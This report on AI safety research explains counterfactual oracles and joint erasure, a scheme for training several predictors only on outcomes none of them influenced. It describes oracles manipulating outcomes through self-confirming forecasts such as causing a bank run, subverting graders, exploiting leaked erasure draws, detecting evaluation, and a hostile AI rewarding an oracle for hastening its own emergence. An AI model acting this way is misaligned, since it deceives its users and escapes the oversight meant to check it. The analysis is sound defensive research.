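# Joint erasure: training several AI predictors only on outcomes that none of them influenced

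## What is a counterfactual oracle, and why does a second one undo its protection?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. Researchers have long been interested in oracles because they seem safer than systems that trade shares or run laboratories, and could still be very useful. The oracles in this report are predictors. A person asks for a quantity, such as a firm's profit next year, and the oracle answers with a number. Once the true figure is known, a grader compares it with the prediction, and the oracle is trained on the result.

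People act on forecasts, though, and their actions change the figure that the grader will later use. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore gain by steering the outcome towards its answer. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. It earns a reward only in the rare episodes when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by steering readers.

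The remedy works only if there is just one such oracle. Once a second oracle answers related questions, people have read and acted on its answer in most of the episodes that train the first. The most direct repair is joint erasure, which hides all the oracles' answers at the same time.

### Self-confirming answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces this worry to a dispute that began in 1928 over whether anyone can publicly predict social events, given that the public may respond. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction exists if the public's reaction varies continuously with the prediction. Machine-learning researchers now call the subject performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as situations where predicting can change reality.

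*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a typical example. A respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The system gets full marks, but it might also have got them for predicting survival. An answer that comes true because people read it and act on it is called self-confirming, or a fixed point of the public's reaction.

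Such an answer need not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing reliably prevents those cases. High and low forecasts therefore both make themselves false. The 1954 result does not apply because the policy makers' reaction jumps at one half.

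To see what a reward for accuracy does in these situations, take the standard tool for grading forecasts, a proper scoring rule. This is a reward formula whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation. The simplest is minus the squared error. With F for the outcome and o for the answer, the score is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², and its expected value splits into two parts:

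−(variance of F) − (expected F − o)²

If the answer o doesn't affect F, only the second part depends on o, and the best answer is the expected value of F. In this sense, the rule rewards honesty. If people read o and react, both parts depend on o. The second part is then zero for any self-confirming answer, and the first part is larger (less negative) for answers that bring about a predictable world, whatever else is true of that world.

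One might conclude that the best-paid answer is always a self-confirming one. That is not quite right, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved for forecasts of probabilities. Under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast almost never sits exactly at a fixed point, so it misstates even what the forecaster itself expects to follow. Their example is a newspaper's AI that announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond, and the real probability becomes

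p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming. With this formula, the highest expected quadratic score, a relative of the squared error for probabilities, is about 0.89. It comes from announcing that the run is certain, after which the run happens with a probability of about 95%. The accurate and harmless announcement of 10% earns 0.82. Although the score rewards only accuracy, it is higher for causing a panic because the outcome is then more predictable.

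A predictor can also arrive at self-confirming answers without steering. Oesterheld and colleagues consider repeated retraining, where each round fits the forecast to the outcomes that the previous round's forecast produced. This process doesn't reward the predictor for influence, but if it converges, it converges to a fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting value. Once there are two oracles, this route matters more than steering.

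### The design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rorke's design grades the oracle only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. E denotes erasure, a random event in which the answer is hidden from people and used only for automatic grading. An episode runs as follows.

1. A person asks the question, and the oracle produces its answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether E happens. The probability can be small, 1% for instance.
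3. If E does not happen, people read o and use it as they like. The oracle's reward is zero, however good the answer turns out to be.
4. If E happens, nobody reads o. At the end of the prediction window, which is the time between the answer and the outcome, a machine compares o with F and pays out S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is P(E), the probability of erasure, times the expected score given erasure. The oracle's answer o cannot change P(E), so the best o maximizes that expected score. Because S is proper, this answer is the expected value of F given erasure, written E(F | E). So the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its report.

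*Understanding Agent Incentives* describes the same arrangement as an alternation between two modes, so that the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world in the same episode. In read mode, the answer can influence the world, but the reward is fixed at zero. In reward mode, the reward depends on the world, but the answer cannot influence the world.

All of this rests on one condition, which Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, wrote out for an oracle that predicts the next observation in a sequence. Given the history and given erasure, every possible observation must have the same probability whatever the oracle predicted. For a single quantity this reads

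P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′) for any two answers o and o′

With several oracles, the condition has to be stronger. The outcome used for grading must not depend on any oracle's answer. From here on, "no-influence" means this stronger condition. For a single oracle, the two conditions are equivalent.

Armstrong adds that the condition makes the answer easy to interpret. The answer is what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction, and that definition isn't circular. An ordinary predictor that takes its readers into account has to produce a self-confirming answer, and nobody can say in advance what that answer will be without a good understanding of how the world responds.

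The order of steps 1 and 2 matters. If the draw came first and leaked, an oracle could give careful forecasts in graded episodes and anything at all in the ones people read. Paul Christiano makes the general point about a closely related design in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the training cases are chosen after the system answers, and it cannot predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that train it and the cases people rely on, so good behaviour in the first group must carry over to the second. A later forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. It adds that the output must stay in isolated storage until the grader needs it, and that training can never stop because the world keeps changing.

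The same post lists problems that remain even with one oracle. The most general is that training might produce a model that optimizes for something other than low error in the current episode, in which case a well-designed reward does not help much. Erasure addresses what the reward encourages, but neither it nor anything built on it gives any assurance about what a trained network has learned.

The answers may also be of limited use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a predictor is asked for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is deleted at once. Heitzig objects to questions of this kind because a person who has just read the answer knows that the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the forecast describes the wrong world. The objection seems right, and it limits where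 the design is useful. If reading the forecast hardly changes the outcome, the forecast still nearly applies. Otherwise, it gives the reader a baseline, and the reader has to work out separately how reading it changes the outcome. The objection doesn't affect the argument about incentives, which is the reason to accept this inconvenience.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i earns 26 − i. If investors read a prediction o, the company earns 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of o, because investors put in more money when the forecast is higher. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

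The profit rule determines where each kind of training can settle. A network that learns only from erased episodes always has the same target for a given company, which is the company's unread profit, b. The network's error can therefore shrink to zero and stay there.

When a network learns from the episodes people read, its predictions change the profits it is trained to predict. If it starts by predicting b, investors react and the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b. Retraining raises the prediction to 1.3b, and the profit rises to 0.7b + 0.78b = 1.48b. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the prediction o converges to 1.75b, the solution of o = 0.7b + 0.6o. There, the network's error on the profits it is trained on is also zero, so a falling error curve alone does not distinguish the two oracles. They can be distinguished only by comparing their predictions with the profits the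 companies would have made without a forecast, which the second network overestimates by 75%.

The counterfactual oracle has a lasting error of its own, of the kind Heitzig has in mind. When people read its answer b, the company earns 1.3b, so the published forecast is always too low by 0.3b. Further training won't remove this error, because the oracle never learns from episodes in which people read its answer.

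### Adding a second oracle

The rest of the argument uses one company from this simulation, with b = 6. The company earns 6 if people read no answer, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6o = 4.2 + 0.6o if they read an answer o. When there are several answers, people act on the latest one, or on the mean if they read several at once. The rule for several answers, and everything below about two oracles, extends Armstrong and O'Rorke's profit rule and is not part of their experiment.

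With a single counterfactual oracle, the answer is 6. An oracle that learns from episodes in which its answer was read ends at the self-confirming answer, 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rorke themselves warned about a second oracle. Suppose each oracle has its own erasure event, E1 for the first and E2 for the second. The first oracle's reward depends on episodes in which E1 happened, so its best answer is E(F | E1), the expected profit when nobody reads the first answer. People may still read the second oracle's answer in those episodes. Users want a protected oracle to forecast E(F | E1, E2), the expected profit when they read neither answer.

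Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe how this could happen without anyone being careless. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its own forecast but everyone sees DeepMind's, and DeepMind's oracle does the same with the roles reversed. If either forecast is not a fixed point, the other oracle has an incentive to move away from it, so only fixed points are stable.

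The firm with b = 6 shows how large the effect is. Give each oracle an independent coin that erases its answer in 1% of episodes. Consider the episodes that train the first oracle, the ones in which its own answer stays hidden. In 1% of these the second oracle's coin has come up too, people read nothing, and the firm earns 6. In the other 99% people read the second oracle's answer and the firm earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times that answer. The second oracle faces the same situation with the roles exchanged, so both settle on the same number o, where

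o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

This gives 0.406o = 4.218, so o is about 10.39. The two protected oracles therefore end almost 4.4 points above the right answer. The unprotected oracle ended at the self-confirming answer of 10.5, which is 4.5 points above the right answer.

| Set-up | Answer | Profit when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Two counterfactual oracles, independent 1% coins | 10.39 | 10.43 |
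| One oracle trained on read episodes | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The oracles drift away from the right answer even if they start there. Suppose both begin at 6, the right answer, and after each round both refit their answers to the average outcome of their graded episodes. Their answers go to 7.78, then 8.84, 9.47, 9.84 and 10.06, with each round closing about 40% of the remaining gap to 10.39. Oracles that can reason about each other might skip these rounds and give 10.39 at once. Adding a third oracle with its own coin moves the answers slightly further from 6, to about 10.50, because an episode that erases one answer now almost never erases the other two.

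Each oracle's own answer still has no effect on the episodes that grade it, so neither oracle can raise its score in those episodes by shading its forecast. Each honestly reports what it expects to happen when its own answer goes unread. In that narrow sense, Armstrong and O'Rorke's protection is intact. But no-influence no longer holds, because each oracle's answers shape the outcomes that train the other. The loop that erasure was supposed to cut now runs through both systems. This is the retraining route to a fixed point again, except that the other oracle's answers take the place of the oracle's own past answers.

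The firm's case has only one fixed point, and 10.39 is just a bad estimate of 6. The bank run is more worrying. Suppose two newspapers each have a protected AI, and leave aside the rare days on which both answers go unread. Each AI then predicts the response to the other's announcement. If both announcements start a little above 60%, the response to each is a somewhat higher probability, and both forecasts climb to 90%. If they start a little below 60%, they fall to 10%. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on where the two forecasts happened to start. Neither AI selects the panic, and the reward does not favour it. The depositors would be no better off than with an oracle that picks the panic for its score, though this case is perhaps less alarming.

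A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning* blames the failure on a lack of coordination, because oracles end up learning from one another when their developers do not use the same random number generator in the same way. The comment already implies the idea of a shared coin. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sets a similar requirement for models instructed to predict a hypothetical world. That world should contain no other AI predictors, or people in it should be ignoring the output of all of them, not just the model's own.

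*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design that does not use erasure. It trains the predictor on a fixed body of data, so the effects of the predictor's published answers never feed back into the current round of training. The paper's safety guarantee is stated for one predictor, and the paper leaves the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

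## How does erasing every answer together restore no-influence?

Two protected oracles drift because most of the episodes that train each one contain the other's published answer. Joint erasure removes those episodes from training. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed that, to prevent this, people should not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Joint erasure builds that rule into the training procedure.

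### The scheme

Suppose there are n oracles. Oracle i gives an answer o_i to a question about a quantity F_i, and the questions may be the same or different. Let A be the event that nobody reads any of the n answers until all n outcomes are recorded. An episode runs as follows.

1. Each oracle receives its question and produces an answer. All n answers go into sealed storage.
2. Once the last answer is in storage, a single random draw settles whether A happens.
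3. If A does not happen, people read all the answers, and every oracle's reward is zero.
4. If A happens, nobody reads any of them. As each outcome becomes known, a machine compares it with the matching answer and pays oracle i the score S(F_i, o_i).

The reward of oracle i is therefore

R_i = I_A × S(F_i, o_i)

This is the formula for a single counterfactual oracle, with A in place of the oracle's own erasure event.

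The definition of A mentions the last outcome because prediction windows can differ in length. Suppose one oracle forecasts a firm's profit for the spring and another forecasts it for the whole year. If the operators unseal the spring forecast in June, investors may react to it, and the full-year profit then depends on an answer in the set, so both answers have to stay sealed until December. The questions can be public, though. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that people can look at the question to establish the correct answer.

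### The proof

The claim is that, in graded episodes, the expected outcome is the same whatever the oracles answered:

E(F_i | A, o1, ..., on) = E(F_i | A)

**Step 1.** Let W be everything that affects the outcome apart from this episode's answers, such as the state of the economy, the weather and chance. Let M be whatever the world has received from the oracles in this episode. The outcome is a function of the two, F_i = f_i(W, M). The function can take any form, so people may react to forecasts in any way.

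**Step 2.** When A happens, M is blank, whatever is in storage. So F_i = f_i(W, blank), and the answers no longer appear in the formula.

**Step 3.** The draw depends on neither the answers nor W. Knowing that A happened therefore gives no information about W, and changing the answers would change neither the draw nor W. The average of f_i(W, blank) over graded episodes is therefore the same for every combination of answers, as claimed. The same argument applies to the whole probability distribution of F_i, so no-influence holds in full.

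**Step 4.** The rest of the argument is the same as for a single counterfactual oracle. No answer affects P(A) or the outcome given A, and S is proper, so the best answer for oracle i is E(F_i | A). This is its forecast for the silent world, where nobody reads any answer in the set.

The main gain over independent erasure is that oracle i's expected reward does not depend on any other oracle's answer. With independent coins, each oracle's best answer depended on the other's, and the two answers reached equilibrium at 10.39. Under joint erasure, an oracle does not need to predict the others' answers, and its best forecast stays the same even if another oracle is badly broken.

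One detail of the equation needs care. If an oracle is well informed about a firm, a high answer is evidence of a high profit even when nobody reads it. Read as a statement about evidence, the equation would then be false. It has to mean that changing the answers, while holding fixed what the oracles know, leaves the outcome alone. Heitzig draws the same line in his own design, where the report counts as an intervention and not as evidence about whatever produced it. (Oracles that treat their own answers as evidence about one another's are a separate problem.)

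A causal diagram also shows this result. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. They then use a standard test called d-separation, by which two points are statistically independent if every path between them is blocked, however strong the individual arrows are. For n oracles, the diagram has an arrow from each answer to the state of the world and an arrow from the world to each reward. Erasing only the first oracle's answer removes one arrow but leaves a path from the second oracle's answer, through the world, to the first oracle's reward. Joint erasure removes all n arrows from the answers to the world. An answer and the outcome still both depend on the information the oracles started with, but holding that information fixed blocks this path. Both also affect the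 reward, but a shared effect creates no dependence between its causes unless one conditions on it. The paper's theorems about incentives cover only a single decision, but d-separation applies to a diagram with any number of oracles.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the ideal version for one oracle as a twin network, with an actual world that the answer can influence and a counterfactual world in which nobody reads it. The reward comes from the counterfactual world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. With several oracles, the counterfactual world must be one in which nobody reads any of their answers. Joint erasure makes this counterfactual world real in a small random share of episodes, so the grader can measure its outcomes.

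### A silent world still has oracles in it

Rubi and Johannes were more pessimistic. They argued that avoiding fixed points between counterfactual oracles requires each one to predict a world where oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train for this. The proof requires only that each oracle predict the silent world, where the oracles exist and people have questioned them, but nobody has read the answers.

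A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post proposed something close to this, a world in which nobody can ever read an oracle's predictions. The commenter argued that people in a world without oracles have a reason to build one, whereas people who could never read an oracle's predictions would gain nothing from building a second. However, the proposal treats unreadability as something like a law of nature, but a coin flip can only make the predictions unreadable for one episode, in a world where people read the oracles last week and expect to read them again next week.

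The silent-world forecast therefore describes what happens when a regular forecasting service is interrupted, not how the economy would run without oracles. W includes the effects of every answer that people read in earlier episodes. People may also react to the blank screen, for instance by postponing an investment until the next forecast. Neither effect breaks no-influence, because the history was already fixed when the oracles answered and the blank screen looks the same whatever the stored answers are.

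### Shared and independent coins

In the running example, the firm earns 6 if people read no answer and 4.2 + 0.6o if they read an answer o. Suppose two oracles share a coin that hides both answers in 1% of episodes, and they are graded only in those episodes. The firm earns 6 in every graded episode, so both oracles have 6 as their target. If they start at 10.39, where independent coins had left them, both answer 6 after one round of refitting to the graded outcomes and stay there. Any further oracles on the same coin also answer 6. When people read these answers, the firm earns 7.8, as it did with a single counterfactual oracle.

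Two other arrangements look much the same from inside one company, because they too hide each answer in 1% of episodes.

In one of them, each builder tosses its own coin, and the graders score the answers only if every coin comes up "hide". The reward is I_E1 × ... × I_En × S(F_i, o_i). Scoring again happens only when nobody reads any answer, so the proof still holds and every oracle answers 6. The drawback is that grading becomes very rare. With two 1% coins, both answers are hidden in only one episode out of 10,000. In another 198, exactly one answer is hidden and no oracle learns anything. The builders do not need a common coin, but they have to tell each other truthfully afterwards which answers they hid.

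In the other arrangement, which fails, each builder tosses its own coin and grades its oracle whenever that coin comes up for erasure. The reward is I_Ei × S(F_i, o_i).

| Arrangement, with two oracles and 1% coins | When oracle i receives a score | Graded episodes per 10,000 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | The common draw hides both answers | 100 | 6 |
| Independent coins, grading when they coincide | Both draws happen to hide their answers | 1 | 6 |
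| Independent coins, grading on own erasure | Its own draw hides its answer | 100 | 10.39 |

A builder who checks only its own records could easily mistake the failing design, which uses separate coins, for the shared coin. Both show 100 hidden answers per 10,000 episodes and an error that falls during training. The error falls to zero with the shared coin, but with separate coins the mean squared error levels off at about 0.19, because the firm earns 10.43 in 99 out of 100 graded episodes and 6 in the remaining one. On profits of about 10, that looks like ordinary noise. An analyst might discard the 6 as an outlier, but it is the only result that shows what users wanted to know.

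The idea of a common coin comes from a commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, who blamed the failure on builders working "absent coordination to use the same RNG (in the same way)", where RNG stands for random number generator. Wei Dai, who wrote the post, vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example. The commenter admitted to having no real model of manipulative predictions and offered a familiar case with one oracle, a self-confirming forecast that a company's shares will collapse. The commenter added that several groups might independently build such oracles for the stock market. That is plausible, but it does not show how two protected oracles go wrong together. The semiconductor forecasts that Rubi and Johannes later described do show this, and the firm example adds numbers.

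Sharing a generator only works if both companies use it "in the same way". Suppose the generator issues a number between 0 and 1 for each episode. One company hides its answer when the number is below 0.01, and the other does so when it is above 0.99. They never hide their answers together, so every graded episode contains the other company's published forecast. Then o = 4.2 + 0.6o, and both oracles end at 10.5, which is slightly worse than with independent coins.

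Suppose instead that one company hides its answer when the shared number is below 0.01 and the other does so when it is below 0.02. The first company's oracle trains only on episodes where both answers are hidden, so it answers 6. The second company's oracle trains on those episodes and on equally many where investors have read the 6 and the firm earns 7.8. It answers 6.9, the average of 6 and 7.8. So the companies have to agree on the rule for using the number as well as on its source.

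### What the proof takes for granted

The proof rests on five assumptions about the real set-up, each of which can fail: the draw is unpredictable, nothing leaks, the grader is secure, the oracles optimize only for the current episode, and the set is complete.

If the result of the draw leaks before all the answers are in, nothing in the reward restrains the answers that people use, as with a single oracle. This is no longer a remote worry. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, and possibly when they are being trained, and that they adjust their behaviour. Holding the draw after the last answer leaves nothing to detect, but this timing is harder to get right when several companies share one draw, because an oracle that is still working when the result comes out may have access to it.

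Operators can also bias the training by overruling the random draw that decides when forecasts are hidden. Suppose that when nobody reads the forecasts, the firm's profit is 9 in good years and 3 in bad years, and the two are equally common. The operators need forecasts most in bad years, so they refuse to hide them then. All the graded episodes now come from good years, and an oracle that cannot tell good years from bad ones answers 9, although the average profit when nobody reads the forecasts is 6.

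The problem is even worse if the operators look at the answers before overruling the coin, because an answer can then change P(A). A reward based on squared error is never above zero, and a released answer gets zero, so the oracle would do best by giving answers so alarming that the operators always release them. If releasing one answer cancels grading for the whole set, one such oracle could stop the training of all the others.

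The hidden answers must not reach people by another route. Rubi and Johannes expect this to be difficult, because operators will want an answer to every question and will ask again, perhaps in different words. A published answer to one question can also reveal the hidden answer to another if the two are logically connected.

Asking again once is enough to undo the scheme. Suppose the shared coin hides both answers, investors immediately ask the same oracles again with a fresh draw, and the graders score only the original answers. The investors then have a 99% chance of reading a forecast while the original prediction window is still open. The equation for o is the same as for two oracles with independent coins, so both oracles return to 10.39. If the investors keep asking until they get a reply, the oracles end at 10.5. After a joint erasure, nobody can ask any oracle in the set the same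 question again until the window ends, which will take some discipline because people usually ask when they need to know.

A machine has to read the hidden answers to score them, and Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that no oracle can manipulate it. Wei Dai originally argued in a post that a system that only computes the distance between two numbers is too simple to hack. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the score comes from a physical system, which the oracle's output can affect. Making that system hard to hack is then the old problem of building a secure box around an AI. Wei Dai later added a note to the post to say that this view had changed.

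Two different models would pass the same training. One minimizes the true distance between answer and outcome, and the other minimizes whatever number the grader produces. They behave identically until there is an opportunity to tamper. In the proof's terms, if an oracle can subvert its grader, M is not blank in graded episodes. Joint erasure increases this risk because n graders handle answers in the same silent episode, and a message that escapes through any of them can alter the outcomes that all of them use. For oracles that output a single number, a grader that only subtracts and squares is probably good enough. The assumption that the grader can't be subverted is much shakier for oracles that write long texts.

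Step 4 maximizes only the reward in the current episode. With a 1% coin, people read the answers in 99% of episodes, and what they read shapes the world in which later graded episodes take place. An oracle that also counts later rewards could gain by publishing a forecast that bankrupts a firm now, because a bankrupt firm's profits are easy to predict. Erasure doesn't prevent this, since the influence comes through W. Rubi and Johannes describe other incentives for such an oracle. It gains from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximizes total accuracy, and from people no longer asking questions if it minimizes total error.

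A training method described in the discussion under Wei Dai's post would produce such an oracle. It replaces the network's parameters with random ones after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Given enough time, it settles on a network whose behaviour secures success in all later episodes, if one exists. Wei Dai thought that gradient descent, the usual method, should behave better, because each update lowers the error in the current episode, which discourages sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later. Another participant replied that when episodes aren't cleanly separated, as in the real world, a network might still generalize to caring about what comes after. Rubi and Johannes find it at least plausible that training produces short-sightedness by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

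M is blank only if the jointly erased set contains every oracle whose answers influence the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that if people routinely consult a second oracle when the first shows a blank screen, the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use.

A single oracle outside the scheme can completely undo joint erasure's protection. Suppose ten oracles share a coin that decides when all their answers are erased, while an eleventh, which everybody reads, stays outside the scheme and learns from published forecasts. The eleventh's forecast settles at 10.5. When the other ten answers are erased, investors still read this forecast, so the firm earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and the ten oracles learn to answer 10.5 as well.

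Many existing predictors influence a shared outcome in this way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of commute times, which depend on the routes that several navigation apps recommend. If two of three popular apps adopted joint erasure, both would learn to forecast journey times on roads where many drivers follow the third app's recommendations.

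## Which oracles have to be erased together?

Joint erasure works only if the set of hidden answers is complete. When all the oracles answer on the same day, the set is easy to identify. In practice, people consult oracles at different times, so one oracle's prediction window is often still open when others answer. If an oracle forecasts in January what a firm will earn by June, its window includes every forecast that investors read during the spring. The operators have to decide which of those answers to hide, and for how long.

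### How an incentive passes backwards

Researchers took up this question because of an extreme case. In *Contest*, a forum thread from 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. A user called cousin_it suggested asking it to predict a message. If the oracle's answer stays hidden, people wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the grader compares it with the prediction. People could also relay messages from further ahead by including in each message what that week's oracle predicts. cousin_it immediately advised against this. If a hostile AI gains control at any point along the relay, it can write the messages from then on, and an honest oracle will predict what it writes.

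Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of gaining control in any month. A message from one month ahead then has a 1% chance of coming from such an AI. A message relayed through twelve months has a chance of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, so reading it today exposes the reader to a whole year's risk.

Armstrong then analysed a version in which the oracle has a motive. Nobody reads the oracle's forecast, and before the window closes someone builds a hostile AI. The AI gains control of the outcome or the grader, so it can give the oracle a perfect score. It does so only if reading the hidden answer would have led people to build the AI sooner. An oracle that foresees this scores best by giving such an answer, and in the other 99% of episodes people do read it. In terms of the no-influence proof, the answer has escaped from storage, because the AI reads it and sets the outcome accordingly.

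*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists the general problem of a hostile agent gaining control of an oracle's training data or reward. The agent could be a future AI or an existing unfriendly government.

In this bargain, the AI rewards the oracle in an episode where nobody read the answer, in return for a benefit that the AI could have had only if people had read it. Decision theorists call this kind of problem counterfactual mugging. In the original puzzle, someone who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, knowing that a willing payer would have won a prize if the coin had landed the other way. Wei Dai pointed out in *Contest* that the danger exists only if the AI is disposed to reward the oracle in this situation. The oracle needs no such disposition, because its answer affects its score by ordinary cause and effect.

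When prediction windows overlap, this incentive spreads to earlier oracles. Suppose that a hostile AI would appear on day 100 if every oracle were honest, that prediction windows last 30 days, and that a suitable answer causes the AI to appear 5 days after people read it. An oracle that answers on day 70 is scored on day 100, so it has a reason to give such an answer, and the AI then appears on day 75. An oracle that answers on day 45 now has the same reason, because its window ends on day 75, and the AI appears on day 50 instead. An oracle that answers on day 20 then has the same reason, which moves the date to day 25.

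Each step gains 25 days, the length of the window minus the time the AI takes to appear. If the AI takes longer than the window to appear, no step is possible, because an oracle gains nothing from events after its window closes.

The chain can only speed up a hostile AI that would have appeared anyway. Whether oracles could create such an AI by cooperating without communicating is a separate problem. The chain also requires an oracle with remarkable foresight and enough room in its answer to say something consequential. That is far-fetched for an oracle that gives a firm's profit to the nearest million, but less so for one that writes long texts.

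Even when nobody is hostile, overlapping windows let oracles that answer at different times gradually converge, as the two oracles with independent coins did. The same fix helps in both cases.

### Armstrong's definition of the set

In Armstrong's repair, if an oracle's window runs from date d to date d′, its set consists of every oracle whose answers come out between those dates. The oracle then has to predict what happens if its own answer and all of theirs stay hidden.

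In the example, this stops the chain after one step. The oracle that answers on day 45 is scored only in episodes where the day-70 answer also stays hidden. In those episodes the AI doesn't appear on day 75, and nothing else in the window can raise the oracle's score for a harmful answer. Only the oracles that answer from day 70 onwards have the original AI in their windows, so the AI can arrive at most 25 days early. Joint erasure helps with the relayed messages too. During a silent month the people writing the message have no oracle to consult, so the chance that it comes from a hostile AI falls from 11% to 1%.

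Joint erasure can't prevent the remaining step, because the operators can't hide the hostile AI itself. Armstrong suggested guarding the oracle with a shutdown system that cancels all of the oracle's reward for the year if a takeover seems imminent. The oracle would collect this reward continuously, with later rewards counting for much less. An AI that arrives late in the year could then offer only a small reward, and the oracle would risk losing a larger one by accepting it. This seems a sensible extra precaution, but it relies on people noticing the takeover in time.

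Armstrong added that the repair requires a full definition of the set. Oracles run by other people are the obvious difficulty. An operator has to know that they exist, know when they answer, and be able to silence them. Publication is also too narrow a test. A trading firm might consult an oracle privately and never show anyone the forecast, but its trades still move the price on which other oracles earn their scores. The set therefore has to include any answer that a person or a machine acts on, whether or not anybody publishes it. (How much harm an oracle outside the set does depends on how far people rely on it, which is a question about residual influence.)

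A list drawn up on date d can't name an oracle that someone will switch on 20 days later, but a rule that nobody may use any oracle's answer before d′ can cover it. The grader doesn't give scores until d′, so the operators can check then whether anyone broke the rule, and cancel the scores if so. This gives the oracles no new way to influence outcomes, because their answers are in storage and can't affect whether somebody builds another oracle.

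Cancelling scores biases the training in the same way that operators do when they refuse to hide forecasts in bad years. People are most likely to build or borrow a forbidden oracle in a crisis, when they badly want a forecast. The remaining scores come mostly from calm periods, so the oracles learn little about crises.

### Answers that people have already read

Armstrong's set leaves out answers that came out before d. This is harmless for the chain of incentives. An earlier answer is already fixed, and the oracle that gave it had no reason to make it harmful if that oracle's own set was complete, unless a hostile AI was due within its window.

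Old answers cause a different problem because people remember them. The earlier calculations for the firm assumed that investors who see a blank screen ignore past forecasts, but more realistically, some keep using the last forecast they read. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) studies this kind of memory. In its setup, each outcome depends on both the latest published model and the current state of the population, which can reflect all earlier models. In one example, the population responds to a mixture of past models, and in another, the influence of older models fades geometrically.

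The fading version is easy to apply to the firm, which earns 6 if investors use no forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if they use a forecast o. Let w be the weight that the last published forecast still has when the firm closes its books. The profit in a silent episode is then

(1 − w) × 6 + w × (4.2 + 0.6o)

If the operators keep retraining the oracle on such episodes and publishing the result, it settles where its forecast equals this profit:

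o = (6 − 1.8w) / (1 − 0.6w)

With no memory, w is 0 and the oracle answers 6. With perfect memory, w is 1 and it answers 10.5, as if there had been no erasure.

Suppose the weight halves every 10 days. After a 30-day silence it has fallen to one eighth, and the oracle settles at 6.24. The oracle would settle at 6.03 after 60 days and at about 9.8 after one day.

As with other repeated retraining, this drift can occur without any steering, because people remember the oracle's past answers and those memories affect the outcomes it is trained on. The remedy is to start the silence some time before the window opens, so that the influence of old forecasts can fade.

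How long that takes depends on the kind of memory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of published models, and under that assumption no waiting period is certain to be enough. For example, a factory that investors financed because of an old forecast is still standing after everyone has forgotten the forecast.

Waiting longer has a drawback, because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to any forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that in earlier models with memory, past predictions fully determine the environment. It adds outside changes, so the answer that retraining should settle on can move. These changes make it hard for the operators to measure the effect of memory. If profits fall between day 30 and day 60 of a silence, the cause might be the fading influence of an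 earlier forecast or a weaker economy.

### How long a silence has to last

Because an oracle's whole window has to be silent, a silence is less productive than its length suggests.

Suppose each oracle's window lasts 30 days and the silence lasts 60. An oracle that answers on day 10 has a window that closes on day 40, during the silence. An oracle that answers on day 45 has a window that runs to day 75, but people start reading forecasts again on day 60. The grader can therefore score only the oracles that answer in the first 30 days. Those that answer in the second 30 days must still stay hidden so that they don't influence the outcomes used to score the others, but they receive no score themselves. A 90-day silence would allow scores for the first 60 days, and a 30-day silence only for the day it begins.

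The operators have to accept that some answers will stay hidden and ungraded. If they extended the silence until every hidden answer had its score, the extension would hide more answers, whose windows would require another extension, and the silence would never end.

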